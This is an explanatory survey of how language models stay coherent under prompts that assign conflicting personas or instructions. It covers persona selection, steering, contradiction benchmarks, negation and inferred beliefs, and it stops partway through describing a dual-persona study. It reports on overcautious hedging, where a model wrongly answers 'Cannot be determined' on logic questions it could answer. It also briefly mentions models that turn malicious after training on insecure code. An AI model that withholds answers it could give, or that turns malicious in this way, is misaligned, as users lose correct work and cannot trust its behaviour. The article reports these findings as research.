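# Coherence of language models under prompts that demand incompatible personas or directions

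## Personas, prompts and the meanings of coherence

A large language model is a neural network trained to predict text. Chat models such as ChatGPT and Claude are trained further to answer users as a helpful assistant would. They can also answer as a pirate, a stern examiner or a fictional machine, and researchers call any such character, role or set of traits a persona. Most prompts call for one persona at a time, but some call for incompatible personas or directions: two opposed characters at once, two instructions that no single answer can satisfy, or an identity whose description contradicts itself.

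Researchers use prompts of this kind to study coherence, meaning how well a model's answers, choices or internal states fit together. This matters in practice because companies deploy one model under many sets of instructions and users add their own, so unplanned conflicts arise. A more basic question is whether anything in the model stays fixed when its persona changes. Most published experiments use small or mid-sized models, and a result from one model may not hold for another.

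### How a chat model produces text

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, describe the model as a conditional probability distribution, P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁ … wₙ). It assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the tokens so far (the context). Software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the context and runs the model again. Because the draw is random, the same prompt can produce different replies on different runs, and one early token can change the rest of a reply.

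In pretraining, the first stage of training, developers train a network to predict how books, articles, code and forum threads continue, which produces a base model. In *The Persona Selection Model*, an essay on the AI company Anthropic's research blog, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) explain how a base model becomes an assistant. Developers format the text as a dialogue between a user and an "Assistant", put the request in the user's turn, and let the model complete the Assistant's turn. During post-training, they adjust the network to make the completions they prefer more probable. The resulting helpful character is the default assistant persona, which a chat model shows when nobody has assigned another.

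The usual way to assign another persona is a system prompt, which is a set of instructions placed before the conversation, usually by the developer or the operator of a service. It can be as short as "You are a pirate". The model receives it as tokens at the start of the context. Some models have no separate slot for a system prompt. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) used one of these, Gemma-3-27B, and so put the persona instruction at the top of the user's message. Two studies that assign a persona may therefore do so in slightly different ways.

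### Activations, probes and steering

The network computes many intermediate numbers, called activations, between reading a token and predicting the next one. Beckmann and Butlin (2026) describe this process in *Where is the Mind?*. The network turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of blocks. In each block, an attention layer brings in information from other positions in the text, and a second layer combines and enriches the information at each position. A final step converts the last vector into probabilities for the next token. Many researchers think that certain directions in this space of vectors correspond to recognisable features, so that a vector's position along a direction shows how strongly the feature is present.

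A linear probe is a simple classifier that reads a property from a model's activations. To build one for truth, a researcher records the activation vector v for each of many true and false statements, then finds the weights w and offset b for which w·v + b best separates the two groups. The direction of w is then a truth direction. A good probe shows that a classifier can read the information from the activations, but not that the model uses it.

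Steering tests more directly whether the model uses a direction. The researcher changes v to v + m·d while the model runs, where d is the direction and m the strength, and observes whether behaviour changes. Researchers often compute d by taking the average activation on examples that show a trait and subtracting the average on contrasting examples. If the trait belongs to a character, d is called a persona direction, or persona vector, and several groups have measured these for large sets of roles. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) found in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* that steering had orderly effects in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct only while m stayed within a moderate range, and had no clear effect in phi-4-mini-instruct.

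### Role-play and persona selection

Shanahan and colleagues proposed role-play as a way to talk about chat systems without treating them as people. They argue that if a base model's context opens with a description of a character and some sample dialogue, the most plausible continuation is whatever that character would say next, so the system plays that character. The conversation then extends or overwrites the brief opening description, and the character changes.

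Shanahan and colleagues argue that a language model, unlike an actor who studies one role in advance, maintains a distribution of characters that fit the context so far and narrows it as the dialogue goes on. They illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A person who says "I have thought of an object" has normally thought of one, but a chat model doesn't have to pick one, because it can generate each answer to fit the earlier ones. If the player gives up, asks for the object and then regenerates that last reply, the model will sometimes name a different object that also fits the earlier answers. They point out that a model that writes its choice down in a hidden note would be an exception. They take no position on whether characters exist as separate representations inside the network.

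Their discussion concentrates on base models. *The Persona Selection Model*, by Marks and colleagues, applies the same idea to systems after post-training and acknowledges that others had it first. According to its formal statement, given in full in the forum version, pretraining teaches a model a distribution over personas, including many hypotheses about what the Assistant is like. Each post-training example is evidence that adds weight to the hypotheses that predicted the rewarded response and reduces the weight of the others. The result is still a distribution, so chance and context still affect which Assistant appears in a given conversation. The essay explicitly does not claim that the Assistant is one coherent persona across contexts, and it leaves open how much of a model's behaviour personas explain.

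Much of the evidence for the persona view consists of odd results that the view helps explain. For instance, models trained to write insecure code can turn malicious in unrelated conversations, supposedly because malice is a trait of the sort of character who would sabotage code. In the comments on the LessWrong posting of *The Persona Selection Model*, one reader objected that the theory could have explained the opposite result just as easily, because most people who write insecure code are careless and mean no harm, so a model that stayed benign would also have fitted. Someone replied that the training code looked egregious, and offered a cleaner example in which a model trained to use archaic bird names went on to state that the United States has 38 states. The objector admitted that this was harder to explain away. The objection still has force, particularly for prompts with conflicting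 personas, because someone who can choose the personas and their weights after seeing the output can explain almost any result.

Another reservation is that the default persona may not be just one character among many. In *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026), G. and Lindsey report that post-trained models implicitly recognise when a text is their own output and respond with much more concentrated predictions. They interpret this as a shift from simulating a character towards being one. In *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026), Asvin G. had Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct write short news summaries as various characters, then asked it, under its default persona, whether it had written them. The model gave a probability of 0.89 that it had written the librarian's summaries and 0.05 that it had written the pirate's. So some assigned personas are close to the default and others are far from it,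 which matters when an experimenter sets two of them against each other.

### The mixture formula

Both views have the same simple mathematics behind them. Suppose a context leaves several personas possible, and persona k has weight wₖ, with the weights adding up to 1. Then

p(text | context) = Σₖ wₖ · p(text | context, persona k).

The probability of a text is the sum over all personas of each persona's weight times the text's probability under that persona. In *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026) write this sum as an integral over a speaker's unstated condition, including emotions, beliefs and goals. Each new sentence s changes the weights by Bayes' rule. A persona's new weight is its old weight times p(s | persona), divided by the sum of these products over all personas.

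If two personas, A and B, each have weight 0.5, and the model's first sentence is five times as likely under A as under B, the new weight of A is (0.5 × 5) / (0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 1) = 5/6. A second sentence that favours A as strongly would raise it to 25/26. The weight changes without any new instruction because each sentence the model writes becomes part of the context and counts as evidence about who is speaking.

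Suppose the question in this example has a yes-or-no answer, and that A answers yes with probability 5/6 and B with probability 1/6, independently each time. Over many fresh runs, half the replies will begin with yes and half with no, so two runs contradict each other 50% of the time. Within a single run, a second answer contradicts the first only 10/36 of the time, about 28%. Those contradictions come from the variation in each character's own answers. The additional contradictions between runs arise because the prompt left the choice of speaker open, while the network and the distribution it computes from the prompt stay the same. In an unstable model, the proportion of yes answers would itself change when an experimenter changed something irrelevant, such as the wording, and detecting this takes many samples per wording.

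Kang and colleagues make the same point about simulated people. A few demographic traits fit a vast number of individuals, so a model run twice from the same short description will probably invent conflicting traits. "This is not a model error", they write, because the experimenter has sampled two different people. They suggest adding each invented trait to the context before asking anything further.

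All this is an idealised description of behaviour. Nobody has found a circuit that stores a list of personas and multiplies weights. *R²A* (Zhang, You et al., 2026) uses a similar formula for personas that a prompt specifies, but calls it a functional decomposition and does not require separate modules for choosing a persona and acting it out. The mixture formula is also limited when prompts conflict. A mixture of A and B yields text by A or text by B, so an answer that blends the two needs a third persona, someone who is torn or who compromises, with its own weight.

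As a summary of behaviour, it does have some quantitative support. Bigelow and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct up to 128 example answers in keeping with a persona, such as a psychopathic or a nihilistic one, and measured how likely it was to answer the next question as that persona would. They modelled the log odds of the persona as a·m + b + γN^(1−α), where N is the number of examples, m is the steering strength, b is the starting log odds, and a, γ and α are fitted constants. Predictions for steering strengths left out of the fit correlated with the model's behaviour at r = 0.98. The log odds grew more slowly with the number of examples than in the arithmetic above, where every sentence multiplies the odds by the same factor. The formula was also fitted to averages, and it compares one persona with its absence, which is an easier case than two rival personas.

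G. found a similar pattern in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct without giving it any examples. The model answered a question about the night sky as a noir detective, a pirate captain and a drill sergeant, and G. measured each reply's surprisal (how improbable its tokens were) for the same model under a plain assistant prompt. Over the first 20 tokens, the average surprisal was two to three times what it was under the matching role prompt, but the gap had narrowed considerably by token 80. A shift of weight from the Assistant to the pirate would produce that curve, but the model might also produce it by simply picking up pirate vocabulary from the preceding text. G. labels the first explanation, the Bayesian one, speculative.

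Chat models may also fit the formula less well than base models. Kang and colleagues compared seven base models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, of 7 to 24 billion parameters, with their instruction-tuned versions. The base models predicted human dialogue about as well as their own output, while the tuned versions predicted it markedly less well than their own. They conclude that tuning makes the speaker's personality largely independent of the context. This is a stronger claim than any in the persona selection model, according to which context still matters after tuning. The results on the two Llama chat models suggest that it does, at least when the cues are heavy.

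### Five senses of coherence

The word "coherence" covers several properties, and a model can have one of them and lack another.

In its most familiar sense, coherence means that everything a model asserts can be true together. Researchers check this with contradiction probes, which ask for the same judgement in several forms. When Marks and colleagues asked Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 3 + 5 = 8, the model confirmed the sum in its hidden reasoning but began its reply by calling it incorrect, then retracted that in the next line and apologised. Their best guess is that the model was combining two incompatible ideas of the Assistant, one who answers "No" to simple yes-or-no arithmetic questions and one who knows arithmetic. If so, an ordinary contradiction can be a small persona conflict that no prompt asked for. Saying that a model contradicts itself also assumes a single speaker, and philosophers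 disagree about which entity, if any, holds a model's beliefs.

A model may avoid contradictions and still make choices that don't match its stated probabilities. If it gives rain a 70% chance and then bets against rain at even odds, the stated probability is not what guides the bet. A model's preferences can also affect its probabilities. Marks and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue a text in which a coin flip decides between a task it prefers and one it likes less. In one version, it gave 88% to the side that brought the preferred task and 1% to the other. Its base model typically stayed near 50%. These are next-word probabilities, and asking the model to state the odds would be a separate measurement.

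Faithfulness to a persona is how closely a model's behaviour matches its assigned character. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) used a judge model, a language model that labels another model's responses, to sort replies into full role-play, partial role-play (the model still identifies as an AI) and none. Faithfulness can conflict with agreement, since a faithful portrayal of a muddled character will contradict itself. Stable answers may not show faithfulness either. *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control* (2026) gives the example of a model that is assigned a persona with a certain appetite for risk and asked about the colour of a phone case. A model that ignored the persona would answer the colour question identically every time, so the experimenters also check that the persona changes decisions about risk.

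Stability over time means faithfulness maintained throughout a conversation. In Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, Lu and colleagues found that coding and how-to questions kept the model in its default persona, while emotional disclosures and pressure to reflect on its own workings reliably moved it away. The mixture formula predicts some movement, because every turn adds evidence about the speaker. Some change is also appropriate, since an assistant that learns a new fact halfway through a conversation ought to answer differently afterwards.

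The stability of internal representations is a property of a model's activations and may not show in its answers. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) reports that information represented as factual at the start of a conversation can shift to the non-factual side by the end, or the reverse, although generic information unrelated to the conversation mostly does not shift. This is a problem for anyone who trains a probe on short, neutral prompts and then applies it deep inside a role-play. A changed reading may mean that the model now represents the statement as false, or only that the direction the probe learned no longer tracks truth, and the reading alone is not enough to tell which.

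## Ordinary tests: rephrased questions and inferred beliefs

Contradiction probes do not assign the model a persona, so they measure how consistent its answers are in ordinary use. Experiments with conflicting personas need this baseline. If a model gives incompatible answers under two personas, the experimenter has to know how often it would have contradicted itself without them.

Most of this research treats coherence as agreement between answers. Newer studies test whether a model's choices are consistent with the probabilities it states.

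### From a base question to a score

A researcher starts with a base question and its correct answer, writes versions of the question that keep or reverse that answer, and asks the model each one separately. Gu and Chen (2026), in *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, give an example in which rain always makes the ground wet and it is raining.

| Form | Wording | Correct answer |
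|---|---|---|
| Base | "Is the ground wet?" | Yes |
| Contrapositive | The rule becomes "If the ground is not wet, then it is not raining" | Yes |
| Double negation | The question becomes whether it is untrue that the ground is not wet | Yes |
| Negation | "Is the ground not wet?" | No |
| Passive voice | "Is the ground made wet?" | Yes |

"If P then Q" and its contrapositive, "if not Q then not P", are true in exactly the same situations. One negation swaps yes and no, and a second swaps them back. The passive voice is a control because it changes the grammar but not the logic.

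Researchers can then score the answers by how often they agree with each other or by how often they are all correct. Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021) reported both scores in *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*. They tested BERT and similar models of that period, which fill in a blank in a sentence, on 328 phrasings of 38 kinds of fact. For example, a model might have to name the network on which the series *Homeland* "premiered", and then the one on which it "originally aired". BERT-large was right on 48.1% of the standard phrasings and gave matching answers to 61.1% of pairs of phrasings, but it got every phrasing right for only 29.5% of the facts. A baseline that always gave the most common answer for each kind of fact was perfectly consistent but only 23.1% accurate.

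*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) tested whether GPT-4's forecasts stayed consistent when questions were negated or paraphrased. Telling the model to write out the opposite question and answer both together brought it close to a perfect score on negation, within a tolerance of 0.2. Telling it to first put each question into a standard wording did not clearly improve its consistency on paraphrases, so a fix for one kind of inconsistency may not reduce another.

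Chat models still change their answers when a question is reworded. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, tested 13 of them with random sampling switched off, so that only the wording could produce a difference. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, Qwen3-1.7B scored 16.9% both on the original questions and by majority verdict across paraphrases. The majority verdict differed from the original one for 23% of the questions, but the gains and losses cancelled out. GPT-4.1 was much steadier on school mathematics, where the two verdicts differed for 3% of questions, although 15% of its question sets contained at least one disagreement. Within the Qwen3 family, larger models and models that reasoned at length before answering were more stable.

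### CRTBench

Gu and Chen built a benchmark, CRTBench, to find out which logical operations cause inconsistent answers. It has 350 families of five questions each, spread evenly over seven kinds of reasoning. Besides the forms in the example, some families use De Morgan's laws (which turn "not both" into "not one or not the other") or rewrite words such as "all" and "some". The model must answer "Yes", "No" or "Cannot be determined", and a family counts as consistent only if all five answers are correct.

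In April 2026 they ran GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini, each at two reasoning settings (none and high), along with Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini. All figures below are percentages.

| Model | Base accuracy | Family consistency | Contrapositive | Double negation | Negation | Passive voice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 98.9 | 60.3 | 72.4 | 84.6 | 94.6 | 98.7 |
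| GPT-5.4-mini, high reasoning | 96.0 | 85.4 | 94.5 | 92.3 | 94.0 | 98.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.9 | 86.6 | 93.8 | 93.1 | 98.6 | 98.7 |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 92.9 | 86.6 | 93.4 | 95.4 | 92.3 | 99.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 95.1 | 86.9 | 92.8 | 93.1 | 96.9 | 94.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.9 | 89.4 | 95.9 | 96.0 | 98.6 | 94.3 |
| o4-mini | 98.6 | 96.9 | 98.6 | 98.0 | 99.1 | 99.7 |

GPT-5.4-mini almost always answered the base question correctly but still failed two families in five. Random slips can't explain this, because if it had answered each of the five questions correctly 98.9% of the time, independently, about 94.6% of families would have passed. At least 38.6% of families must have had a correct base answer and a wrong answer to another form, so Gu and Chen are right that this model's answers often really do disagree. Prompting it to think step by step barely helped (61.7% of families passed),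 while the high reasoning setting helped a lot.

But family consistency measures correctness, so a model with a firm false belief could answer all five forms consistently and still fail. A model that declines to answer also fails.

GPT-5.4's family consistency was 86.6% with and without reasoning, but its scores on individual question types changed. Reasoning raised its score on nested negation from 50% to 94% and on conditional fallacies from 84% to 98%, and lowered its score on quantifiers, the questions about "all" and "some", from 92% to 20%. With high reasoning, it answered "Cannot be determined" to 119 of the 250 quantifier questions, all wrong according to the answer key. Its other 131 answers were correct. It therefore failed 40 of the 50 quantifier families because of the "Cannot be determined" answers, not because it gave contradictory yes and no answers.

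Gu and Chen call this overcautious hedging. It is still mildly incoherent, because the model withheld an answer to 38 of the double negations but only 24 of the base questions. Some of the caution may be reasonable, because in modern logic "all unicorns are white" can be true when there are no unicorns. It therefore doesn't follow that some unicorn is white, and a careful reasoner might hesitate over questions of this type. With the quantifier families excluded, high reasoning raises GPT-5.4 from 85.7% to 97.7%.

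Gu and Chen define the columns for single forms as the share of families in which the model got both the base question and that form right, but the columns probably measure something else. By that definition, o4-mini could not score 99.1% on negation, because it got only 98.6% of the base questions right and every family has a negated form. The numbers would make sense if they counted agreement with the model's answer to the base question, right or wrong.

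Some question forms are also loosely named. For the base question of whether cats are mammals, the "contrapositive" asks whether it would be incorrect to claim that cats are not mammals, which is another negation. GPT-5.4-mini's low contrapositive score may therefore partly reflect trouble with negation. Gu and Chen checked the questions by hand but did not measure how much independent readers agreed on the answers.

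### Trouble with "not"

These tests often use negation because the correct relation between the answers seems clear, but in English a yes-or-no reply to a negated question can be ambiguous. Someone who replies "No" to "Is the ground not wet?" might mean that it is wet or that it isn't.

Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, measured how much this kind of ambiguity can matter. They gave 29 models simple inferences with words such as "probably" and "might", mostly with step-by-step reasoning switched off. Some questions began "Is it incorrect that...?" and others "Is it not correct that...?", which literally mean the same thing. Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 78.5% of the first kind right and 17.5% of the second, and Claude Opus 4.7 fell from 78.1% to 20.8%. As Hasan and colleagues point out, the second wording is ambiguous.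 People often use it to invite agreement, and that reading reverses the correct answer. Scored that way, Sonnet 4.6 would have been right about 82% of the time. The drop may therefore reflect a fair interpretation of the question rather than a failure of logic.

Many models are also biased toward one answer. To detect this, Hasan and colleagues computed accuracy separately for questions whose correct answer is yes and those whose correct answer is no, then took the lower figure. A model that always answers yes scores 0, and random guessing scores about 0.5. Only nine of the 29 models scored above 0.5, with Gemma 4 31B the highest at 0.675. Qwen3 0.6B answered yes to nearly every question, which gave it 54.8% accuracy overall but only 0.095 on the stricter measure. A model with this bias will contradict itself on almost any negated pair, whatever it knows about the subject.

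The same problem occurs with moral questions. In *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, Elkins and Chun (2026) gave 16 models a set of dilemmas. In one, a repairman cannot pay for his daughter's surgery and could easily rob a store. The model had to agree or disagree that he should rob it and, in a separate run, that he should not. If agreeing with one proposal means rejecting the other, the two rates of agreement should add up to 1. For eight US commercial models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, they added up to 0.92 on average. For four small models (Llama 3.2 1B, Gemma 3 4B, Granite 3.3 2B and Phi-4-mini), they added up to 0.46, because these models mostly rejected both proposals.

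Rejecting both is not always a contradiction, since a person who thinks an act is allowed but not required would also reject both. Elkins and Chun checked for this by having people read 198 responses, and only one response took that position. But the readers also found that the forced choice exaggerated the instability. Of 102 responses that the scoring had counted as support for the act, 39 did not support it, and in 25 of those the written reasoning opposed it. The format required a decision before any reasons, so a model could give one answer and then argue for the opposite.

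Plain rewording seems to affect moral verdicts far less. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026), GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3.5-397B each gave the same verdict on at least nine of ten paraphrased pairs. With only ten pairs, though, the true rates could easily be 20 percentage points lower.

Some failures on negation have little to do with what a model believes. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) asked eight models questions such as "What is *not* the capital of Spain?" When a model had answered the ordinary question correctly, it gave the same answer to the negated one 37% to 71% of the time, depending on the model. The rate was about 40% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 52% for GPT-5.6 Luna. Models repeated the answer more often when they were more confident of it, which is the opposite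 of what one would expect if the repetition came from shaky knowledge.

Their analysis of activations suggests why. In Gemma 3 12B, the word "not" weakens the components that retrieve "Madrid" and strengthens others that promote a standard substitute from the same category, such as "Paris". If the support for "Madrid" is strong enough, the model still answers "Madrid". When the researchers removed the average change that negation makes to the activations at the end of the prompt, the original answer returned in up to 48.6% of cases. A model that answers "Madrid" both times has failed to apply the "not", and it can fail this way without holding two opinions about the capital of Spain.

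An experimenter can avoid the word altogether. Imel and Qi (2026), in *Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?*, invented small worlds with exactly two possible outcomes, such as a token that is either red or blue, and asked for the probability of each in separate requests. If q₀ and q₁ are the two answers, the discrepancy is

δ = q₀ + q₁ − 1,

which should be zero. (A method called contrast-consistent search looks for the same relation in a model's activations.) Qwen3-4B, Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-3-4B all failed. For each of them the discrepancy was two to ten times the change that a paraphrase produced, so it stood well above the noise floor, the variation that appears when only the wording changes. On 2,304 further requests, taken from a simulation in which agents exchange opinions, Qwen's two probabilities added up to 1.18 on average.

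Imel and Qi also distinguish biased averages from unstable individual answers. Suppose a model answers each of the two questions with either 0.2 or 0.8 at random. Its average answers are both 0.5, so they sum to 1 as they should, but the sum of a single pair of answers is off by 0.3 on average. An experimenter who asks each question once will see a contradiction half the time, but averaging many runs will hide it. A model that always answers 0.5 passes both tests even if it has learnt nothing about the token.

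### Agreement as a sign of correctness

Companies often want to know whether an answer is right when nobody has the correct one to hand, and agreement is a tempting substitute. Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026), in *Is This Your Final Answer?*, test a version of this idea that they call cross-contextual consistency, or C3. They put a sentence on the right topic, but with no bearing on the answer, in front of the question. Before asking which EP the singer Rosalía released in 2019, for example, they remark that artists may release an EP in any year of their career. They sample 30 answers with and without such additions and calculate

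C3 = 1 − D(answers to the original, answers with added context),

where D is a distance between the two sets of answers, scaled to run from 0 to 1.

Wu and colleagues compared C3 with two simpler measures on 16 models, including several from the Llama and Mistral families. The simpler measures were self-consistency, which is agreement among repeated answers to an unchanged prompt, and agreement across paraphrases. The comparison used AUROC, the chance that a correct answer gets a higher score than an incorrect one, so guessing would give 0.5. On arithmetic word problems, C3 reached 0.917, against 0.861 for self-consistency and 0.841 for paraphrases. On short factual questions, the figures were 0.823, 0.792 and 0.773. On school statistics, C3 reached only 0.597, and the others did slightly worse. The researchers found a cluster of statistics questions on which models gave the same wrong answer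 whatever the added context.

Stable errors of this kind are common even in strong models. In *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026) gave GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 questions from professional finance exams and a set of financial calculations. They varied each question in up to ten ways, such as reordering the options, translating it or adding irrelevant text. Highly consistent answers were wrong less often than the rest (5.8% versus 33.7%), but they made up about 90% of all answers and so still contained 60% of the errors. In more than three quarters of those cases, the model gave the same wrong answer to every variant. Asking a second model would catch only some of these stable errors, because the two models shared 159 of them, compared with about 45 expected if their mistakes were independent.

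A test of coherence would count the same wrong answer to every variant as a success. CRTBench would score it as a failure, and a C3 user would take it as a sign of knowledge. Each reading can be reasonable for its own purpose, but a study of personas needs the first, because two characters may well agree on something false.

### One belief behind sixteen answers

People also fail contradiction probes, yet others still find it useful to say that they believe things. Smolin and Wilder (2026) therefore apply a more lenient test in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. For each case that a model considers, they check whether a single number, interpreted as the model's degree of belief, can predict its answers to many different questions about that case. This follows interpretationism, the philosophical view that a system has beliefs if attributing them to it predicts its actions well enough.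 Smolin and Wilder use this view to guide measurement without committing themselves to it.

The study used 500 cases from each of three domains. In the first, the model reads a patient's profile and judges whether the patient has chronic kidney disease. In the second, it reads a transcript of Werewolf, a party game with hidden roles, and judges whether a certain player is a werewolf. In the third, it reads about a social science experiment and judges which of two conditions will produce the higher average result.

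Each case gets 16 prompts. Three ask about likelihood: one for a numerical probability, one for a rating from very unlikely to very likely, and one for a choice among five ranges. Another asks for a plain decision, such as whether to screen the patient. The remaining 12 ask for the decision under a stated rule, and they come in matched sets of three. For the kidney patient, one set runs as follows:

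- screen if the probability of disease is at least 33.3%;
- screen or not, given that missing a sick patient costs twice as much as screening a healthy one;
- accept or decline a bet that gains two points if the patient is sick and loses one point otherwise.

These are the same problem for anyone who wants the best average result. If the probability of disease is p, the bet gains 2p − (1 − p) on average, which is positive when p exceeds 1/3. The expected loss is 2p without screening and 1 − p with it, and these are also equal at p = 1/3. With a ratio of r instead of 2, the threshold is 1/(r + 1). Smolin and Wilder used ratios of 2, 4, 9 and 19, which give thresholds of 33.3%, 20%, 10% and 5%.

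They connect the hidden belief z, a number between 0 and 1, to each decision j by the formula

logit Pr(aⱼ = 1 | z) = αⱼ + βⱼ · logit(z), with βⱼ > 0.

Here aⱼ = 1 means that the model takes the action, and logit(x) is the log odds, ln(x/(1 − x)). The slope βⱼ sets how sharply the decision depends on the belief, and αⱼ shifts the switching point, logit(z) = −αⱼ/βⱼ, where the model takes the action half the time. If β = 2 and α = 1.39, a model screens the patient 50% of the time when its belief is 1/3, 80% of the time when it is 0.5, and 20% of the time when it is 0.2. With a larger slope and the same switching point, the model would come closer to always screening above 1/3 and never screening below it. A further assumption is that the model's stated numerical probability varies around z, which ties z to the ordinary scale of probability.

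The formula's simplicity matters because a flexible enough formula could encode any pattern of answers in a single number. The slope must be positive, so a stronger belief can only make the action more likely.

Smolin and Wilder tested the idea by fitting the constants on some cases and making predictions on new ones. They estimated z from the three likelihood answers alone and predicted the 13 decisions, then did the reverse. The nine models were Gemma 3 at 4B, 12B and 27B, Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B, DeepSeek V3.2, GLM-5, and GPT-5.6 Luna and Terra. For the most capable models, the predictions put pairs of cases in the right order 80% to 95% of the time and explained 60% to 90% of the variation in the answers. The predictions were much less accurate for weaker models, and accuracy broadly rose with a general index of capability. The strongest models remained predictable when Smolin and Wilder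 fitted the formula on two of the three framings, or two of the three domains, and predicted the third. Using two numbers for z instead of one did not improve the predictions.

For the best models, the stated probability alone gave over 90% of the predictive performance of all the other answers together, so asking a strong model how likely something is is a good way to predict what it will do. Smolin and Wilder plotted the switching points of Gemma 3 4B, Qwen3 32B and GPT-5.6 Terra, and Terra's were closest to the thresholds in the instructions. The weaker models switched at different points in the three framings. They also often needed a higher probability before they would bet, and Smolin and Wilder note that risk aversion could justify this.

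Models do worse on a stricter test. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) collected models' forecasts of events built from stock returns and calculated how much an opponent would be guaranteed to win by betting against them. Such a guaranteed win, called a Dutch book, is possible only if the probabilities are incoherent. They found substantial incoherence, and irrelevant details in the prompt could increase it tenfold.

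These findings are compatible because Smolin and Wilder's formula allows for any constant distortion. Take a model whose probabilities for an event and its opposite always add up to 1.18, the average that Imel and Qi found for Qwen3-4B. It would pay 1.18 for a pair of bets that together return 1, and so lose money every time. It could still rank the patients correctly from least to most likely to be ill, and the constants αⱼ and βⱼ would account for the rest. Also, none of the 16 prompts elicits the probability of the opposite event, so they would not reveal the problem.

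A model's decisions may also draw on information that its belief leaves out. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) provides a test for this. Suppose a model gives two patients the same 20% chance of disease but tends to screen the one who is ill. Its decisions then reflect information missing from the 20% estimate, so that estimate cannot be the whole belief behind them. Smolin and Wilder applied the test to their inferred z and found that, for highly capable models, the decisions contained little information that z did not capture, below 5% on their relative scale.

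A model could produce these results without a stored belief. Every prompt includes the full case and tells the model to reason before it answers, so a model that worked out its estimate afresh 16 times from the same patient profile would show the same pattern. Smolin and Wilder accept that a sceptic could grant all their results and still deny that the models believe anything. Their figures also cover only the cases where all 16 answers were readable, which was 63% of the Werewolf cases for Llama 3.1 70B.

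### Beliefs along different lines of reasoning

A belief that predicts behaviour could belong to the trained network, which is the same in every conversation, or to one instance of it, meaning the network together with the text so far. Smolin and Wilder investigate this by branching the model's reasoning. For each of 30 cases per domain, they had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 write five separate pieces of reasoning about the question, without settling on a number. They then continued each piece five times, asking for a probability each time, which gave 25 answers per case.

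The choice of reasoning typically accounted for about half of the variation in answers within a case, whereas it would have accounted for none if only the network mattered. A second experiment collected all 16 answers after each of 20 pieces of reasoning. Answers predicted other answers that followed the same reasoning better than answers that followed different reasoning, sometimes by a wide margin. But predictions across different reasoning usually kept some of their accuracy, so the instances had something in common.

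Smolin and Wilder conclude that a model's beliefs change meaningfully as it deliberates, but their experiment supports a slightly narrower claim. They did not ask for a probability before the reasoning began, so they could compare the final probabilities from different lines of reasoning but not how far any of them had moved. A share of one half also doesn't show how large the effect is, because the total variation could be large or tiny. The lesson for persona research is that two answers from fresh runs may differ because the model reasoned its way to different conclusions, without any change of character.

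In all of these experiments, the model has no reason to speak in two ways. Gu and Chen prompt it to be "a logical reasoning assistant" for every version of a question, Smolin and Wilder assign no character at all, and Wu and colleagues checked that their added sentences did not favour any answer. In the mixture formula, the weight can stay on much the same persona throughout. A model can therefore do well under these conditions even if its judgements belong entirely to the default assistant persona and would reverse under another.

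## Two opposed personas given equal authority

In *Silent Arbitration*, Lee, Kum and colleagues (2026) told five models to adopt two opposed personas at once, then examined which persona each reply favoured and whether the reply mentioned the conflict. Both personas were in the same system prompt, neither had priority, and no rule covered what to do when they disagreed. The paper calls this kind of conflict "co-authoritative". An experimenter can't say which persona the model should have obeyed, as they could if one instruction outranked the other, the way a developer's often outranks a user's. Coherence here therefore means how well a single reply fits both personas, and whether the model tells the user when no reply can fit both.

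### Eight pairs and a horse race

Lee and colleagues based their eight pairs on published datasets and questionnaires. For example, the buyer and the seller come from a collection of negotiations over Craigslist listings, and the risk-taker and the risk-avoider come from DOSPERT, a questionnaire about risky choices. Each persona has a short description, and several explicitly rank one value above a competing one. The plain-speaking explainer would "rather be understood than be complete", while the quantitative analyst would rather be hard to follow than leave out a caveat. The two moral personas directly contradict each other, since the Kantian holds that certain acts are wrong whatever their consequences and the utilitarian holds that no act is wrong in itself.

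Each pair had its own set of 20 ordinary tasks, ten designed for each persona, so that an unbalanced set of questions could not tilt the results toward one of them. Each pair also had one direct question asking whether the two personas are compatible.

Suppose that a user asks whether to bet a day's pay on a horse race. For the risk pair, each model would face that question under six different system prompts:

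| Condition | System prompt |
|---|---|
| No persona | "You are a helpful assistant." |
| Risk-taker only | "You are a bold risk-taker", with a description |
| Risk-avoider only | "You are a cautious risk-avoider", with a description |
| Conjunction | "You are both a bold risk-taker and a cautious risk-avoider", then both descriptions |
| Dual persona | The model "simultaneously" holds two personas, and each description follows its own label |
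| Fused traits | "Here is who you are", then both descriptions without any labels |

All three double prompts end with an instruction to respond as one speaker. The conjunction, for instance, ends with "Respond to the user as this single person, in the first person."

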